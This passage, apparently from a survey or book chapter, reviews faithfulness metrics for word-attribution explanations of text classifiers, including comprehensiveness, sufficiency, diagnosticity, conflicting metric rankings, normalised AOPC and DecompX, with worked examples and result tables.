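If $R_i$ is the rationale from method $i$ and $p(x)$ now stands for the probabilities of all the classes, the rule chooses the method with the largest

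$$\delta_i = \Delta\bigl(p(x),\ p(x \setminus R_i)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose one method returns "dull, film" for the five-word review and another returns "dull, lifeless". Masking the first pair leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.9, and masking the second lowers it to 0.5, so the rule returns "dull, lifeless". They also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the plain difference in the predicted class's probability, which worked about equally well. A fourth measure, perplexity, was worse.

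The experiment used six methods: attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and LIME. The classifiers were BERT for SST and AG News, RoBERTa for MultiRC, and SciBERT, a BERT trained on scientific papers, for Evidence Inference. Rationales contained 10% of the text for Evidence Inference and 20% for the other three datasets.

Chrysostomou and Aletras normalise both deletion grades by comparing them with the effect of an input of zeros. With $p$ again for the probability of the predicted class and $x_0$ for the zero input, normalised comprehensiveness is

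$$\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ p(x) - p(x \setminus R)\bigr)}{p(x) - p(x_0)}$$

when the zero input lowers the probability. A score of 0.5 means that removing the rationale has half the effect of removing everything. They also reverse sufficiency, so that higher is better for both grades. In the table, "best fixed method" is the method with the highest score when the same one is used on every text of the dataset, and all rationales consist of the top-scoring words wherever they appear.

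| Grade (higher is better) | Choice of method | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Best fixed method | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| | Chosen for each text | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency | Best fixed method | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| | Chosen for each text | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Comprehensiveness goes up on all four datasets, by a lot on MultiRC and AG News and by 0.03 to 0.04 on the other two. Sufficiency goes up on AG News and down on the other three. On MultiRC, the top-scoring words are far from sufficient, whichever method picks them.

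The best fixed method also differs from dataset to dataset. LIME gives more comprehensive rationales than scaled attention on MultiRC but less comprehensive ones on SST. To match the figures for the best fixed method, a user would therefore have to know in advance which method suits the dataset, which isn't necessary with the rule that chooses a method for each input.

### How much of the gain is built in

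The rule selects for nearly what comprehensiveness measures. With two classes, as in SST and MultiRC, the divergence increases steadily as the probability moves away from its original value. The rule therefore selects the most comprehensive of the six rationales, except when masking makes the classifier more confident.

Selecting this way improves the average whether or not the methods are any good. If $c_{ij}$ is the comprehensiveness of method $i$ on text $j$, and there are $N$ texts, then

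$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i c_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{ij}$$

The left side is the score of the per-text choice, and the right side is the score of the best fixed method. The two are equal only if a single method is best or tied for best on every text.

The effect can be large even for random rationales. For the five-word review, a random pair of words contains both "dull" and "lifeless" one time in ten, so its average comprehensiveness is 0.04 before normalisation. Choosing the best of six random pairs raises the average to 0.19, because at least one of the six contains both words 47% of the time, even though each pair was drawn without any information about the classifier. A fair control for the rule would therefore be the best of six random rationales rather than a single random one.

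Their test of removing methods one at a time has the same weakness. Comprehensiveness fell as the set of methods got smaller, which Chrysostomou and Aletras take as a sign that the approach works, but a maximum over fewer options can hardly go up. The size of the falls is more informative. On Evidence Inference, leaving out scaled attention lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.70, while LIME and scaled attention alone reached 0.80, so the other four methods added little.

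Sufficiency offers better evidence because the rule doesn't use it to choose a method, so gains in sufficiency aren't explained by the arithmetic of choosing the maximum. The per-text choice was significantly more sufficient than a fixed method in 18 of 24 comparisons (six methods on each of four datasets). It usually fell short of the best fixed method but beat most of the others, which helps a user who doesn't know which method suits the data.

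Combining the methods' scores worked less well than choosing a method for each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras normalised the scores of all six methods, averaged them for each word and took the rationale from the resulting ranking. They then masked the rationales and used an F1 score to measure how often the classifier kept its original predictions, so lower is better. The averaged ranking scored 63.2, against 54.4 for the per-text choice, and was also worse than the best single method. This is further evidence against trusting the majority, although the F1 score favours the per-text choice for the same reason that comprehensiveness does.

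### Choosing the length and the shape too

The rule can also choose the length of a rationale. It masks the top word, then the top two, and so on up to the fixed length, and keeps the length that changes the output most. This shortened the average rationale from 20% of the text to 16% on SST and AG News, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. A shorter rationale can be more comprehensive because some lower-ranked words may count against the label, so masking them raises the label's probability again.

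On SST, however, choosing the length lowered the best fixed method's comprehensiveness from 0.54 to 0.52. That shouldn't normally happen if the search includes the full length. The search probably stops one word short, which matters in 18-word sentences, where 20% is only three or four words.

In a third variant, the rule also chooses between scattered words and a continuous span. When the rule made all three choices, comprehensiveness on the four datasets, in table order, was 0.57, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.88, and sufficiency was 0.60, 0.06, 0.39 and 0.49. On Evidence Inference, a fixed method with continuous spans had a sufficiency of 0.85, compared with 0.43 for scattered words, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.55. A rule based only on what happens when the rationale is removed will tend to reject such spans, even though they may be better for a reader who wants enough evidence to support the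 prediction.

The rule also has the problem with damaged text, since Chrysostomou and Aletras used ordinary classifiers that had not been trained on texts with gaps. It may select a rationale only because masking those words leaves an unfamiliar text.

Computation is a smaller concern. Choosing among six methods requires scores from all of them, including LIME, but then adds only six forward passes. Choosing the rationale length as well took about 3.1 seconds per text on MultiRC when testing every length, and 0.5 seconds when testing lengths in steps of 2% of the text. The larger steps lowered comprehensiveness only from 0.63 to 0.62.

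## Rankings that reverse when the faithfulness metric changes

When Chrysostomou and Aletras chose a method for each text, comprehensiveness went up on all four datasets and sufficiency went down on three. Whether their rule helps therefore depends on the metric, and so do comparisons between individual methods. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example from a CNN trained on SST film-review sentences. They scored the words of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" with four methods and ranked the results by sufficiency and by a decision-flip metric, which, like the erasure test of Serrano and Smith, depends on how soon the predicted label changes.

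| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |

The rankings can reverse even when neither metric is faulty. Deleting LIME's top words changes the label quickly, but those words alone don't preserve the prediction well. The same conflict appeared with the one-word rationale "good" for "not good". A developer choosing between LIME and occlusion for this sentence still has to decide which ranking to follow.

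### Six metrics

Chan and colleagues compared six metrics. Two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over the same five lengths as in ERASER. For the other four, let $s_k$ be the score of the $k$-th highest-scored token, $x_{\setminus k}$ the text without that token, and $x_{-k}$ the text without the top $k$ tokens.

- **Single-token flip test:** 1 if deleting the top token changes the label, and 0 otherwise.
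- **Fraction flip test:** the smallest $k/n$ for which deleting the top $k$ of $n$ tokens changes the label, or 1 if the label never changes. Lower is better. This is the decision-flip metric in the table above.
- **Correlation:** $-\rho\bigl(s_k,\ p(x_{\setminus k})\bigr)$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over all tokens. It is high if deleting a high-scored token lowers the probability more than deleting a low-scored one.
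- **Monotonicity:** $\rho\bigl(s_k,\ p(x_{-(k-1)})\bigr)$, which compares the scores with the probability as the tokens disappear one after another, highest-scored first.

The Shapley scores for "a dull and lifeless film" are 0.2 for each adjective and 0 for the other words. As the words are deleted from highest score to lowest, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These have the same ranking as the scores, so monotonicity is 1. The same scores fail the single-token flip test because the label stays "negative" without "dull". The correlation metric is undefined for every method because deleting any single word leaves the probability at 0.9.

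The correlation metric also has a built-in favourite. An occlusion score is $p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k})$, so by this formula occlusion gets a perfect 1 on every text where the metric is defined. (Chan and colleagues' description in words suggests that tokens disappear cumulatively, in which case this would not hold.)

### How often a metric beats chance

To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used to test their soft grades. Ideally, it would be the probability that a metric gives the better grade to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two real explanations that is, so random scores serve as the less faithful one:

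1. Pick a random text from the test set.
2. Pick one of six sets of scores at random: LIME, occlusion, or the plain gradient or integrated gradients, each with the mean or the L2 norm.
3. Give every token of the same text a random score between 0 and 1.
4. Check whether the metric gives the real scores a strictly better grade than the random ones.

They repeated this for 8,000 pairs per combination of dataset (SST, IMDB and AG News) and classifier (BERT and a CNN). The table gives the share of pairs in which the real scores won, averaged over the three datasets, and the average number of times the metric runs the classifier.

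| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction flip test | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Single-token flip test | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

With 8,000 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. Comprehensiveness clearly has the highest diagnosticity on BERT, but the top three metrics are nearly tied on the CNN, where monotonicity scores highest on SST and IMDB. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency largely because they take much less computation than monotonicity, which needs 193 model runs for an average IMDB review.

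The single-token flip test scored far below a coin toss, with real scores winning only about 10% of the pairs, because most pairs were ties, which count against the metric. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for recent attribution methods, deleting the top token changes the label in at most 14% of texts. The real scores can win only when the label changes, so the test could hardly have scored much above 14%. If random scores won 2% of the pairs on BERT and each tie counted as half a win, the test would score about 53%.

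The flip test is therefore nearly useless for judging a single explanation, but it may still be useful for comparing methods over a dataset. If one method's top token changes the label in 14% of 8,000 texts and another's does so in 8%, the difference is far too large to be chance. Diagnosticity measures how well a metric judges individual texts, whereas most published comparisons use averages over a dataset.

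### What beating chance does not show

A metric can reliably separate real scores from random ones without showing whether LIME or integrated gradients is more faithful. A metric that gave 1 to any scores computed from the classifier and 0 to random scores would have a diagnosticity of 100%, but it would rate all real methods the same. The film-review example is less extreme. For the CNN on SST, sufficiency has a diagnosticity of 71.5% and the fraction flip test has 63.8%, both above chance, yet they rank LIME and occlusion in opposite orders.

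Some of the real scores in the tests by Chan and colleagues may be no better than random ones, as in the tests by Zhao and Aletras. They prove that their estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$ if, in every pair of real and random scores, the real ones are more faithful with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. But on BERT, the signed mean of the gradient carries almost no information about the classifier. If Chan and colleagues kept the sign in their mean version, about one BERT pair in six compared noise with noise, and even a perfect metric would have scored only about 92%.

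Diagnosticity also depends on the methods and settings. Zhao and Aletras found 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness, about half of Chan and colleagues' figure, but they tested a different set of methods, and their normalised version replaces negative scores with 0, which may create ties. On SST and AG News, diagnosticity rose and then fell as rationales got longer, because long random rationales contain enough of the evidence to be hard to outscore. On MultiRC, rationales with 30% of the text had better faithfulness scores than those with 20%, but those scores were less diagnostic.

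A harder test would replace the random scores with a believable explanation that is wrong for the classifier. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for explanations that large language models write in ordinary language. They edited a model's knowledge to produce two versions, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other version. All seven metrics they tested often failed to beat chance. Metrics with continuous scores did better than yes-or-no metrics, consistent with the ties in the flip test. The result does not carry over directly to word scores, but a similar test of word scores could use classifiers trained on different planted tokens.

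### Three explanations, each best on a different metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that metrics can reverse each other's rankings even when each is computed exactly. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the metrics put in opposite orders. Their proof uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures how well the scores $\phi$ predict the effect of changing the input:

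$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, and lower infidelity is better. In their example, each change removes one of four features, which we can think of as words. Infidelity is then the average squared difference between each word's score and the drop in the output when that word is removed.

The model's output, rescaled to a probability, is 1.00 with all four words. Removing only word 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it to 0.40, 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, respectively. With only two words left, it is 0.05 for words 1 and 2, 0.35 for words 2 and 3, 0.30 for words 3 and 4, and 0.25 for words 1 and 4. The rationale is the two highest-scored words.

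| Explanation | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Explanation A consists of the exact occlusion scores, so its infidelity is 0, but it scores worst of the three on both deletion metrics. Words 1 and 2 have the largest effects when removed one at a time, but the model outputs only 0.05 when they are the only words left. Explanation C has the highest comprehensiveness because removing words 3 and 4 leaves only that pair.

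Adding a word never lowers the output in this example, so the reversals don't depend on strange model behaviour. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce them, so the proof does not show how often reversals happen in practice.

Evidence from other kinds of data suggests that conflicts are common. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* that metrics disagree on classifiers for tabular data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that process documents, found that the rankings of explanation methods by infidelity and by one monotonicity metric had no correlation with the rankings by the other faithfulness metrics. Sensitivity-n, which compares the total score of a group of features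 with the effect of removing them, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other metrics.

### Choosing a metric by the use of the explanation

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of highlighted words doesn't specify which claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it. A list of scores could also predict how much the output would change without each word. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity test these three claims, respectively.

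They describe any such metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They write eight published metrics in this form and argue that the choices have to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues study the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists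 late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The example does not show that occlusion would be a better basis for the notice, because occlusion gives two factors a score of 0 when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty, as it does for "dull" and "lifeless". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against using the Shapley ranking in some cases but does not provide a rule to replace it. The purpose does imply that an explanation of a refusal should compare the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold.

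The choice of faithfulness metric for a text classifier's rationales should depend on how they will be used. Comprehensiveness or a flip test is better for finding which words to change to get a different label, because the prediction must depend on those words. If someone will read the rationale instead of the full document, it needs to be sufficient.

### The case that some metrics are just worse

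When metrics conflict, Chan and colleagues favor the one with higher diagnosticity, meaning the one that more reliably separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a reliable metric may not measure what the user needs. This is a good objection to using diagnosticity to choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since a three-point lead on BERT doesn't show whether the user needs the words that are necessary for the prediction or those that are sufficient for it.

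But the purpose of an explanation doesn't explain every conflict between metrics. The single-token flip test and comprehensiveness both test whether the prediction depends on the chosen words, but the flip test is coarser, and most explanations get the same score on it. Soft and ordinary comprehensiveness also test similar claims, yet Zhao and Aletras found that DeepLIFT performs very differently on them. Its scores beat random ones in 56.1% of cases under the soft version, the highest share of the five methods, and in 37.2% under the ordinary version, the second lowest. These two figures can't both be good guides to whether DeepLIFT finds the words that the classifier depends on.

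*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also treats this as a measurement problem, arguing that perturbation metrics may unfairly penalise some methods because their scores remove different amounts of information. It corrects the soft metrics for the expected information loss.

### Choosing the winner by changing the metric

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, are more pessimistic about deletion metrics in general. They point out that deleting the top words and measuring the fall in probability is itself a way of attributing importance, and is the same as occlusion when only one word is deleted. They argue that the metric therefore measures how similar a method is to occlusion, or to whatever form of removal the metric uses, rather than how faithful the method is.

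One experiment compared three attribution methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Occlusion deletes parts of the text, while Marg marginalises over possible replacements for them. HEDGE repeatedly splits the text into smaller spans and scores each span by replacing the other words with padding tokens. The experiment measured AOPC and the area under the probability curve (AUC) with different ways of altering the text.

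| Method | Delete top words: AOPC (higher is better) | Delete top words: AUC (lower is better) | Replace top words: AOPC (higher is better) | Replace top words: AUC (lower is better) | Pad unimportant words: AOPC (higher is better) | Pad unimportant words: AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |
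| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |

Occlusion ranks above Marg when the metric deletes words but below it when the metric replaces them, whichever summary score is used. Each method wins when the metric alters the text in the way most similar to its own. With replacement, however, Marg's lead on AOPC is only 0.013, and Ju and colleagues don't report the spread over seeds.

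HEDGE's win is weaker evidence for their argument because its metric changes two things at once, using padding tokens and altering the unimportant words instead of the important ones. Altering the unimportant words makes the metric closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, so HEDGE may just be better at finding words that are enough for the prediction. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly argues that rankings on deletion and insertion metrics are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features.

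Deletion directly tests what the classifier would do without certain words, so if that is what the user wants to know, a metric that resembles occlusion can be a good one, and it is fair for occlusion to do well on it. But the ranking can depend on whether the gap is left empty or filled with a padding token or another word, which few users care about. The problem is worse with classifiers that have never seen texts with gaps. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or a source of measurement error, and say that the answer may depend on the setting.

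Ju and colleagues also criticise metrics based on the assumption that similar texts should get similar explanations. They built a classifier that selects 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence and predicts the label from those words alone, so the words it used are known. They then searched for rewordings with a similar meaning and the same predicted label but different selected words. Changing up to 10% of the words produced a rewording that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, and changing up to 20% did so for 50.5%. A faithful attribution method would have to score these pairs differently, and a consistency metric would penalise it for that. The search deliberately looked for worst cases, so ordinary rewording probably changes which words the classifier uses less often.

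Ju and colleagues advise researchers to work on making unreliable metrics less misleading instead of trying to improve scores on them. For consistency tests, they suggest using classifiers that are more robust to small changes in wording and excluding low-confidence predictions. Sarpong and Commey instead recommend using several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree. That makes it harder to pick a metric that favours one method, but only if the metrics alter the text in different ways. When Ju and colleagues deleted words, occlusion won on both AOPC and AUC, but it lost on both when they replaced words instead.

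## Scores that depend on the model: normalised AOPC

Deletion scores are hard to compare across classifiers, because they depend on how the classifier uses the words in a text as well as on how good the explanation is. The Copenhagen study's claim that explanations work best for CNNs rests on such a comparison. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that compare AOPC scores across models. They warn that these studies' findings may be misleading, because the lowest and highest possible scores differ between models.

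### Perfect explanations with different scores

The simplest demonstration uses two linear models with four inputs, each of which is 1 if a certain word is in the text and 0 if it isn't:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1 when all four words are present. In a linear model, each weight equals its word's contribution to the output, so the weights are perfect attribution scores.

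Edin and colleagues compute AOPC by removing the words one at a time in some order $r$ and averaging the fall in the output over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\bigr)$$

Here $r_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ words in the order. For comprehensiveness, the order starts with the most important word. As the words are removed one by one, the total fall in the output of $f_1$ is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ it is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90.

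For sufficiency, the least important word is removed first, and a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. The falls are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for $f_1$, an average of 0.50, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for $f_2$, an average of 0.35. This measure is nearly the same as ERASER's sufficiency, since removing the three lowest-ranked words of four is the same as keeping only the top one. But the average now includes the step where no words are left, so for the review "a dull and lifeless film", a ranking that starts "dull, lifeless" gets 0.08 instead of 0.

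Both explanations are perfect, but the explanation of $f_2$ scores better on both metrics, only because $f_2$ relies mostly on one word. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be a good property of a model, but argue that researchers should measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the scores.

Interactions between words also change what a ranking can achieve. Two more models combine the words by logical rules:

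$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4) \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

In $f_3$, either word of a pair such as "dull" and "lifeless" is enough. In $f_4$, both words of a pair such as "not" and "good" are necessary. Edin and colleagues tried every order and found that the AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for $f_3$ and from 0.65 to 0.925 for $f_4$, so the worst order for $f_4$ gets a higher comprehensiveness score than the best order for $f_3$.

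### Rescaling to the reachable range

Normalised AOPC (NAOPC) places a score within the range that is possible for the given model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC}(r) = \frac{\text{AOPC}(r) - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This follows the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0, but the published scores lie between 0 and 1.

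Sufficiency is the same average as comprehensiveness with the order reversed, so the same two limits apply to both metrics. The best possible normalised scores are 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

For the classifier with the dull-or-lifeless rule, the possible comprehensiveness scores on "a dull and lifeless film" run from 0.08 to 0.32. For the classifier that needs both "not" and "good", the scores on "this film is not good" run from 0.16 to 0.40. A score of 0.32 is therefore perfect for the first review. For the second, a ranking that wrongly puts "film" first and "not" second gets 0.32, which becomes 0.67 after normalisation.

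The next table applies the formula to the four toy models. In $f_3$ and $f_4$ the weights are no longer the contributions, so the table uses exact Shapley values, which are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 for both models.

| Model | Reachable range | Comprehensiveness, raw | Comprehensiveness, normalised | Sufficiency, raw | Sufficiency, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
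| $f_2$ | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| $f_3$ (either word) | 0.325 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| $f_4$ (both words) | 0.65 to 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0 |

Normalisation fully removes the difference between the linear models, but when models include interactions, the same method with exact values still gets different normalised scores on different models. For $f_4$, the best order for comprehensiveness removes one word from each pair first, which breaks both pairs in two steps. The best order for sufficiency ranks a complete pair at the top, and no ranking can do both. A normalised score of 0.73 on one classifier and 1 on another therefore doesn't prove that the method describes the second one more faithfully.

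### Finding the limits

The exact version, NAOPC-exact, computes the AOPC for every order of removing the words. Edin and colleagues say this takes $N!$ passes through the model, or about 479 million for a text of 12 words. Fewer passes are enough, because the model's output after removing a set of words doesn't depend on the order of removal. A 12-word text has only 4,096 such sets, and their outputs are enough to find the best and worst orders. But the number of sets doubles with each extra word, so computing exact limits is still impractical for a review of ordinary length.

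The approximate version, NAOPC-beam, builds the orders step by step:

1. Remove each word on its own and keep the $B$ removals with the largest fall in the output. $B$ is the beam size.
2. Extend each of these with every remaining word, add the new fall to the running total, and again keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals.
3. Continue until no words are left. The best total divided by $N$ is the upper limit.
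4. Repeat the search, keeping the lowest totals, to find the lower limit.

The two searches together take about $BN^2$ passes, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC score. With a beam size of 5 and BERT on a single A100 GPU, they took around one minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers only have to compute them once for each model and dataset.

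A beam that is too narrow can miss the best order but can't find a better one, so the estimated range is either exact or too narrow. In the published results, the approximate normalised comprehensiveness was at most 0.04 above the exact value on 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words.

The first version of the paper tested only sentiment data and found a beam size of 5 adequate, though Edin and colleagues conceded that a wider beam might reveal a sudden change. The 2025 revision added AG News, where the limits stabilised only at a beam size of 1,000. At that size, an article of the median length, 37 words, takes about 1.4 million passes, as many as a 512-token review with a beam of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect that AG News needs the wider beam because some groups of words matter only when removed together. This could happen with "A dull and lifeless film", where removing any single word leaves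 the output unchanged, so all five words tie at the first step. A search with a beam size of 1 might remove "a" first and never find the best order, but a beam of 5 keeps all five words as possible first removals.

### Twelve public classifiers

The main experiment in the revised paper uses twelve publicly available classifiers. Six are BERT and RoBERTa models trained on Yelp, IMDB or SST-2, and Edin and colleagues tested each of these on all three datasets. Three more (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) classify AG News, and the last three (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2) classify SNLI sentence pairs. Each test set contains 1,000 texts, except SST-2, which has 400.

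The eight attribution methods are attention from the last layer, DecompX (explained in the next part), input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. Removing a word meant replacing it with the mask token, or with the end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. None of the classifiers was specially trained on masked text, so the limits may reflect how a classifier reacts to unfamiliar input.

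On the short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for the BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible on the RoBERTa but far below it on the BERT.

Edin and colleagues tested how much normalisation matters by ranking the methods within each model, and the models for each method, by both raw and normalised scores. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

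| Dataset | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| SNLI | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| AG News | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The order of the methods barely changes, with tau between 0.81 and 0.99. The order of the models changes much more on most datasets, with tau between 0.25 and 1.0. The most extreme values come from AG News and SNLI, which have only three models each. These values are rough because, with three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

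For a single text and model, normalisation can't change the order of the methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. It can change the order only in the average over texts, where texts with a narrow range of possible scores gain weight. Suppose the scores can run from 0 to 0.8 on one text and from 0 to 0.1 on another. A method with raw scores of 0.60 and 0.02 has a higher average than one with 0.50 and 0.08 (0.31 against 0.29). After normalisation, its average is lower (0.48 against 0.71). Neither average is wrong, but the normalised one gives a lot of influence to texts on which no removal changes the output much.

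Normalisation can reverse the order of two models. On the short Yelp reviews, DecompX has a raw comprehensiveness of 0.51 on the BERT trained on IMDB and 0.61 on the BERT trained on Yelp, but the normalised scores are 0.84 and 0.69. Normalisation matters less on long texts, and Edin and colleagues suggest that this is because most words in a long text have no effect. If the review with "dull" and "lifeless" had 100 words instead of five, the range of possible scores would grow from 0.08–0.32 to 0.004–0.396. The limits would then depend mainly on how far the probability can fall in total, here 0.4, and hardly at all on how the two words combine.

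### DecompX and the order of the methods

DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness scores in most of these tests. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, designed it for transformers such as BERT. It splits the vector at each position into parts that come from the different input tokens:

$$x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ in some layer, and $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part that comes from token $k$. DecompX carries these parts through the network side by side:

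- **Attention** adds up vectors from other positions. If one treats the attention weights as constants, this step is linear, so each part can go through it separately.
- In **layer normalisation**, DecompX divides every part by the standard deviation of the complete vector.
- **The feed-forward network** contains an activation function, which isn't linear. DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for the actual input. If "dull" contributes 3 and "charming" contributes −1 to an input of 2, and the function turns 2 into 1.8, then the slope is 0.9. The parts become 2.7 and −0.9, which still add up to 1.8.
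- **Bias terms**, the constants that each layer adds, belong to no token. DecompX divides them among the tokens, with larger shares for the parts that align more strongly with the bias.

Finally, the classification layer turns the parts at the start marker into one signed number per token and class. These numbers add up to the raw class score, as in integrated gradients. Earlier methods of this type, such as ALTI, reduce the parts to a single number in every layer, skip the feed-forward network and give the same scores for every class. But the constant attention weights are a weakness, because a word that matters only by directing attention to another word gets no credit.

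Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX was consistently more faithful than gradient methods and earlier methods of the same type. They left out LIME and SHAP, citing the Copenhagen study on the two methods' computational demands and reliability. Edin and colleagues included both, but they report scores for only four of their eight methods: attention, DecompX, integrated gradients and LIME. The order of the other four is unknown. The table gives normalised scores on 1,000 Yelp reviews, averaged over the three BERT and three RoBERTa sentiment models.

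| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BERT: sufficiency (lower is better) | RoBERTa: comprehensiveness | RoBERTa: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The order is the same for both architectures and both metrics. LIME ranks ahead of integrated gradients, which also weakens the case for leaving LIME out of the DecompX study. The eight methods don't include the plain gradient with the L2 norm, which did best on BERT in the tests with planted tokens.

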